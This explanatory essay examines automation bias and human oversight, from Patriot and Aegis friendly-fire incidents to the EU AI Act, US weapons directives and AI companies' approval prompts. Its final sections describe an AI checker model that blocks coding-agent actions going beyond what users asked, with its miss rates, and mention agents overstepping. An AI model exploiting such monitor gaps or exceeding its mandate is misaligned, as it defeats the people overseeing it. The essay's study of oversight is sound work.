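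The report predicted the remedy less well. Hawley wanted to study flexible automation, in which operators would choose how much to hand over to an expert system. He suggested that such a system might let the Army shorten training, with more skilled people at higher levels making the harder decisions. After 2003 he argued instead for more expertise in the crews. He recognized in 1994 that flexible automation could create new problems, citing an experiment by Adelman and colleagues in which an expert system helped operators concentrate on urgent aircraft but made them worse at handling others that also mattered.

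### Why the warning had no effect

The most immediate reason was a lack of funds. Hawley's team was building a simulator to test these ideas, but the Army ended the contract before the team could run the planned experiments. The 1994 report therefore raised questions about air defense crews but had no results to answer them.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 was another reason. Reports of near misses with friendly aircraft were only anecdotal. Hawley says he talked to system and training developers about the risk in 1992 and "got nowhere". The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

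In 2007 Hawley reviewed about 20 years of assessments under MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The assessors had concentrated on matters such as controls, displays and users' opinions. None of the documents he found discussed the shift from operating Patriot to supervising it, or the expertise this required, although his 1994 report had covered both. When tests revealed human errors, the errors were usually called training problems to be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

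Army rules encouraged this. The program manager had to produce a plan to fix any equipment fault that a test exposed. When a test exposed a training fault, the evaluators could tell the training commands but believed they had no authority to demand a plan, so a problem passed from engineers to trainers might never be fixed.

Nearly all of this comes from Hawley, who gave the warning and had reason to remember it as clear. The 1994 report confirms much of his story but not the part about excessive trust. He also admits that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will occur but not when or how often. An Army official in 1994 would have had to weigh an unmeasured risk against a weapon that appeared to work.

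### Did the Navy do better than the Army?

In 2024, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They argued that an organization can build automation bias into its habits. The Army had leaned toward trusting the system, and the Navy toward keeping people in charge. On this view, automation bias depends more on training and doctrine than on the software.

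Some of the Patriot evidence supports them. Nothing in the software required the Army to shorten training or to teach crews not to question the system. The same kinds of error also appeared in the 2006 test, after the Army had changed the software.

But Aegis and Patriot differ too much for a comparison to separate the effects of crews' habits from those of design. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. Aegis lets a ship's officers set rules for which kinds of contact the computer may engage. A cruiser also has a room of people to interpret the tactical picture, and the command post the Army added after 2003 resembled that room. Patriot's crews mostly faced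 ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion.

Navy crews using Aegis have also shot down aircraft by mistake. The *Vincennes* had the larger team, and a false report spread through it because people trusted one another. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators survived. The comparison is good evidence that training and doctrine matter a great deal, but it can't show that they matter more than design. A fairer test would give crews with different training the same software and the same simulated attacks.

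### What accident records leave out

Investigators study the cases in which something went wrong, so their reports don't show how often crews catch a system's errors. Suppose a system wrongly labels 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile and its crews catch 990 of the errors. Each of the ten shootdowns would lead to an inquiry, and someone who read only those ten reports would wrongly conclude that crews never catch the system's mistakes.

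The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign, with some 60 Patriot units in the region, so the system may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very low error rate could have led to the loss of two of them. The record does not show how often operators stopped Patriot from firing at a friendly jet it had misclassified.

The *Vincennes* inquiry contains a rare example of a correct judgment. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner. Its captain decided the plane was no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and emitted no fighter radar signals, and some of his crew recognized it as a civilian flight. The *Sides* was not in the gun battle, so the two crews were working under different conditions. The *Sides* crew's conclusions were written down only because the airliner was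 shot down.

The inquiry also found that US ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, which helps explain why a crew might expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the count does not show how often a crew first misidentified an aircraft and then corrected itself.

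The *Vincennes* tapes recorded what Aegis calculated and which buttons many operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two closest advisers did at their own consoles. The investigators could prove that the correct altitude was in the system, but not who had looked at it.

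## What laws, military rules and AI companies adopted

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "automation bias", which Mosier and Skitka introduced in their NASA-supported research. US rules on autonomous weapons require human judgment but don't name the ways that judgment fails. AI companies mostly rely on prompting users to approve a software agent's actions before it takes them. Few of these arrangements require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors the supervisor catches.

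### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police. The developer, which the law calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on" that output. Another article requires the organization that uses the system, called the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

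The wording closely follows Mosier and Skitka's idea, but the article cites no research, as is normal for a law. It covers overreliance but does not mention underreliance. That focus is defensible in a law meant to prevent harm, though a reviewer who overrules a correct decision can also do harm, for instance by refusing a loan to someone who qualifies.

Some evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias helps. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained some participants to recognize the bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced how often they followed wrong advice (errors of commission) but not how often they missed problems the system didn't report (errors of omission). A recruiter with this training might therefore question a strange rejection but still not look for good applicants the program left off the list.

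Two-person crews in the same experiment made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. That result is relevant to Article 14, which requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. If each person accepts 60 percent of wrong matches, both will accept 36 percent if their errors are independent, but the figure could be close to 60 percent if both are swayed by the same convincing picture. Separate checks should still work better than a crew whose members can influence each other. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

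Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, found nothing in the law's drafting history to explain why it names automation bias and no other bias. They argue that by focusing on providers, the law does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider that puts a warning on the screen cannot stop an employer from giving one reviewer hundreds of applications a day.

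Enforcement will be difficult too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer recognizes automation bias. Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, so a provider could argue that it has complied even if most overseers miss most errors. But the article also says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that they can.

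No one has to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives August 2, 2028. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write technical standards for compliance, which could include a test of whether reviewers catch errors.

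### "Appropriate" judgment over weapons

The US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not name automation bias or cite any experiments, but several of its requirements address faults that investigators found in Patriot:

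- Screens and controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 did not expect the system to fire by itself.
- The armed services must regularly review training so that operators understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions. Patriot crews had not learned that their system misclassified aircraft.
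- The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment.

The directive's definition of failure also includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". This improves on the Patriot tests, in which evaluators referred human errors to the training commands and most were never fixed.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every situation. A crew facing a ballistic missile has seconds to decide, while a staff planning an air strike may have days. This flexibility leaves testers without a fixed standard to apply. Hawley's definition of positive human control, which requires conscious problem solving, would be easier to test because an observer can check whether a crew questions a planted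 misclassification.

The U.S. Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to approve a weapon before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to qualify in their automatic modes. The kind of weapon with the best-documented history of supervisory failure can therefore be fielded without the directive's strictest review, though the testing and training rules still apply.

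The directive's wording may change, because in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June a Senate committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the phrase about appropriate judgment into law. The bill would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", but neither phrase sets a level of performance.

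### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarizes research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. It defines automation bias as a tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". It credits the older work much more clearly than the laws do, citing Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment on accountability and Parasuraman and Manzey's review. It also cites Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's comparison of Patriot and Aegis.

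Bengio and colleagues add newer evidence from 2,784 people who labeled data with AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. Designers can act on the first result, since a form that requires one click to accept an answer but a paragraph of explanation to correct it encourages overreliance.

The report also covers loss of skill, which Hawley had warned about in 1994. It says that clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI fell by about 6 percent after several months of using it. In the underlying study, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The study was observational, so the drop might also reflect changes in the patients or the doctors' workload. If the effect is real,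 an organization that relies on people to catch AI errors may be weakening the skill they need.

The report lists greater accountability and "reliance drills" among its remedies. Rosco Hunter and colleagues proposed these drills in 2024 to test whether people notice mistakes in AI advice. An employer would deliberately give staff some faulty advice, much as companies send fake phishing emails. The idea closely resembles the planted failures that Bahner and colleagues used in training. The evidence for accountability is mixed, since it helped the students Skitka studied but not professional pilots.

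Bengio and colleagues write that human oversight is essential in some safety-critical uses, but that automation bias and how fast people can decide limit it. Their discussion of automation bias does not cover underreliance.

### Can people do the job that the rules give them?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against such rules in a 2022 paper. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that experiments show people are bad at overseeing algorithms because they follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and sometimes add their own biases.

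He also argues that requiring human review can make an algorithm seem safe enough to use even when a government doubts its accuracy or fairness. The agency and the vendor can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The Army relied on Patriot's operators in much the same way.

Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising alternative for Europe.

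Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides correcting errors. In a 2023 article, the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price noted that a person can also explain a decision, slow a process down, treat the people affected with dignity, or bear responsibility for the result. Someone denied asylum may want an official who can hear an appeal and must answer for the outcome, even if the official is no more accurate than a computer program.

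Accountability is a good reason to keep people involved, but it is not enough to justify a rule whose stated purpose is to prevent harm, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It can also be unfair to the person held accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. The Patriot officer whom the Army's board wanted to reprimand may be an example. A fairer rule would make the organization answerable for reviewers' working conditions and measured results, and hold reviewers responsible only for decisions they had the time and information to make.

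### What effective oversight needs

Gaube and colleagues try to specify those conditions in a 2026 framework that came out of a seminar in Germany. One of them, Onnasch, had led the 2014 analysis of levels of automation. The framework builds on older research, treating monitoring as a problem in signal detection and drawing on Brunswik's lens model and Sheridan and Verplank's work.

To monitor successfully, an overseer must have access to evidence of a problem, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer have the skill, authority and willingness to act, and that a useful action be available in time.

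The *Vincennes* met the first condition because Aegis held the correct altitude. It failed the second because some officers did not look at the figure, and the third because others misread or misremembered it. In the lens model, missing evidence lowers predictability, so training cannot fully make up for it. Poor interpretation lowers knowledge, which task information can improve. Knowing which condition failed helps an organization decide whether to change the display, the training or the staffing.

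The framework also divides oversight among people who work on different timescales. A radiologist might correct one report, a developer might look for a decline in accuracy over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. This helps because a reviewer who sees 20 cases a day can hardly notice that the error rate has risen from 1 percent to 2 percent.

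Gaube and colleagues tried the framework as a template in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility in a way that might lead each to rely on the other. But filling in a template shows only whether a plan is complete, and the researchers did not test whether organizations that use it prevent more harm. They list how to evaluate oversight as an unsolved problem, and they accept that real-time human oversight may be impossible for some systems of many interacting agents.

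### DARPA returned to explanation

A system can help an overseer interpret its output by explaining itself. DARPA funded this idea again from 2017 to 2021 in its Explainable AI program. Eleven teams built systems that explained their decisions, and a separate group of psychologists studied what makes an explanation good.

That group included Gary Klein, whose interviews with fire commanders had cast doubt on the earlier decision aids, and William Clancey, who had worked on explanation in expert systems since the late 1970s. In 2019 Shane Mueller, Robert Hoffman, Clancey, Klein and a colleague published a long review of earlier research. They warned that AI researchers were repeating work on explanation from the era of expert systems, often without knowing it.

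The newcomers could have learned from Clancey's own research. With support from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute, he tried to turn MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections, into a teaching program. MYCIN could explain its recommendations by printing the rules it had used. One rule barred giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. A student who knew only the rule could not judge when an exception might make sense, such as when a child had a life-threatening infection that no other drug would treat.

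Many modern explanations of AI output have a similar gap. A program that highlights part of an X-ray shows which area affected its answer but not why that area suggests disease. The doctor has to supply the medical reason, and it may be one the program never used.

In 2021 David Gunning, who had started the program, and three colleagues summarized its results. The teams had run studies with about 12,700 participants in all. The main findings were:

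- People preferred systems that gave explanations to systems that gave only decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them.
- The effort of understanding an explanation could make performance worse.
- Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

The first finding is weak evidence about oversight, because the designs that best reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment were the ones people liked least. The fourth is more encouraging, but it conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The results may differ because some explanations make the answer easier to check, as they did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' studies. The DARPA teams used different tasks and explanations, and the summary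 gives no effect sizes, so it cannot settle the question.

The program took human testing seriously, which many AI researchers at the time did not. Even so, the psychologists' review had to urge researchers to report basic details of their experiments, such as who took part, what instructions participants received and what the control group did.

### How AI companies ask for approval

AI agents that write code or use websites have made human review an everyday task for people with no training as supervisors. Companies typically have the agent stop and ask before it does something risky. When OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it trained the agent to ask before steps such as making a purchase or sending an email. On some sensitive sites, Operator also paused if the user stopped watching. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the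 cases where it should have.

That figure measures the agent's performance, not the user's. If a user then approves 60 percent of the mistaken actions the agent asks about, the prompts stop only about 37 percent of all mistakes (0.92 × 0.4). OpenAI's report on Operator gives no comparable figure for users. Pausing when someone leaves the page shows only that a person is present, not that they will notice a mistake. In the 1993 study, the participants who missed most of the automation's failures were sitting in front of the gauges.

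Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before most actions that could change files or run commands. In October 2025 the company warned that constant requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Its first remedy was a sandbox, which limits the files and websites an agent can reach and lets it work freely within those limits. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent.

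Removing harmless prompts should make each remaining one more informative. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten that the user ought to refuse. If a sandbox removes 840 harmless prompts and none of the ten, the share that deserve refusal rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. Researchers recommended the same remedy for alarms that go off too often. Sandboxing works only if the sandbox contains the actions that no longer trigger a prompt.

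In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove that they were careless, because most prompts probably deserve approval and even a perfect reviewer would have a high rate. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a user with that approval rate refuses 70, which could include all ten harmful actions or none of them. To judge reviewers, the company would need to report separately how often they approve harmful actions and how often they refuse harmless ones.

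### Measuring the program but not the person

Anthropic did report those two rates for "auto mode", which it built to replace many of the prompts. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In tests, this model blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

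The checker does not receive the agent's own messages, so they cannot lead it to approve a bad action. Users do see those messages, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it refers the decision to the user, which resembles Chinnis and colleagues' screening arrangement.

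Anthropic said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. That may be right, but the company gave no miss rate for human reviewers on the same 52 cases. Without one, readers can't tell whether the checker is better than a typical user, or whether the two make different mistakes and would catch more together.

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, but this may be because users who distrusted the agent stopped using it. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session also fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop may be reasonable, since a better agent needs less correction, but it could also be partly due to complacency.

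Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but research on monitoring supports part of it. The alternative is for a user to watch and step in when necessary, but then mistakes go ahead if the user isn't paying attention, as they do at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6.

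In 2024 OpenAI tested reviewers with planted errors. It had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then measured how many of those bugs reviewers caught. CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code, caught more of them than paid human reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. The study also measured how the model performed alone, which many older trials of decision aids did not do. But it tested hired reviewers in a research project, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a similar test of the customers who approve agents' actions.

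Those customers can start approving actions as soon as they install the software, with no training or test. The companies' formal safety policies do not require either. Bengio and colleagues summarize the policies of 12 AI developers, which mostly set out what a company will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The safeguards they list include security controls, attacks by testers and limits on release, but no required level of performance for human reviewers. The summary may leave things out, and companies may run internal tests that they do not publish.
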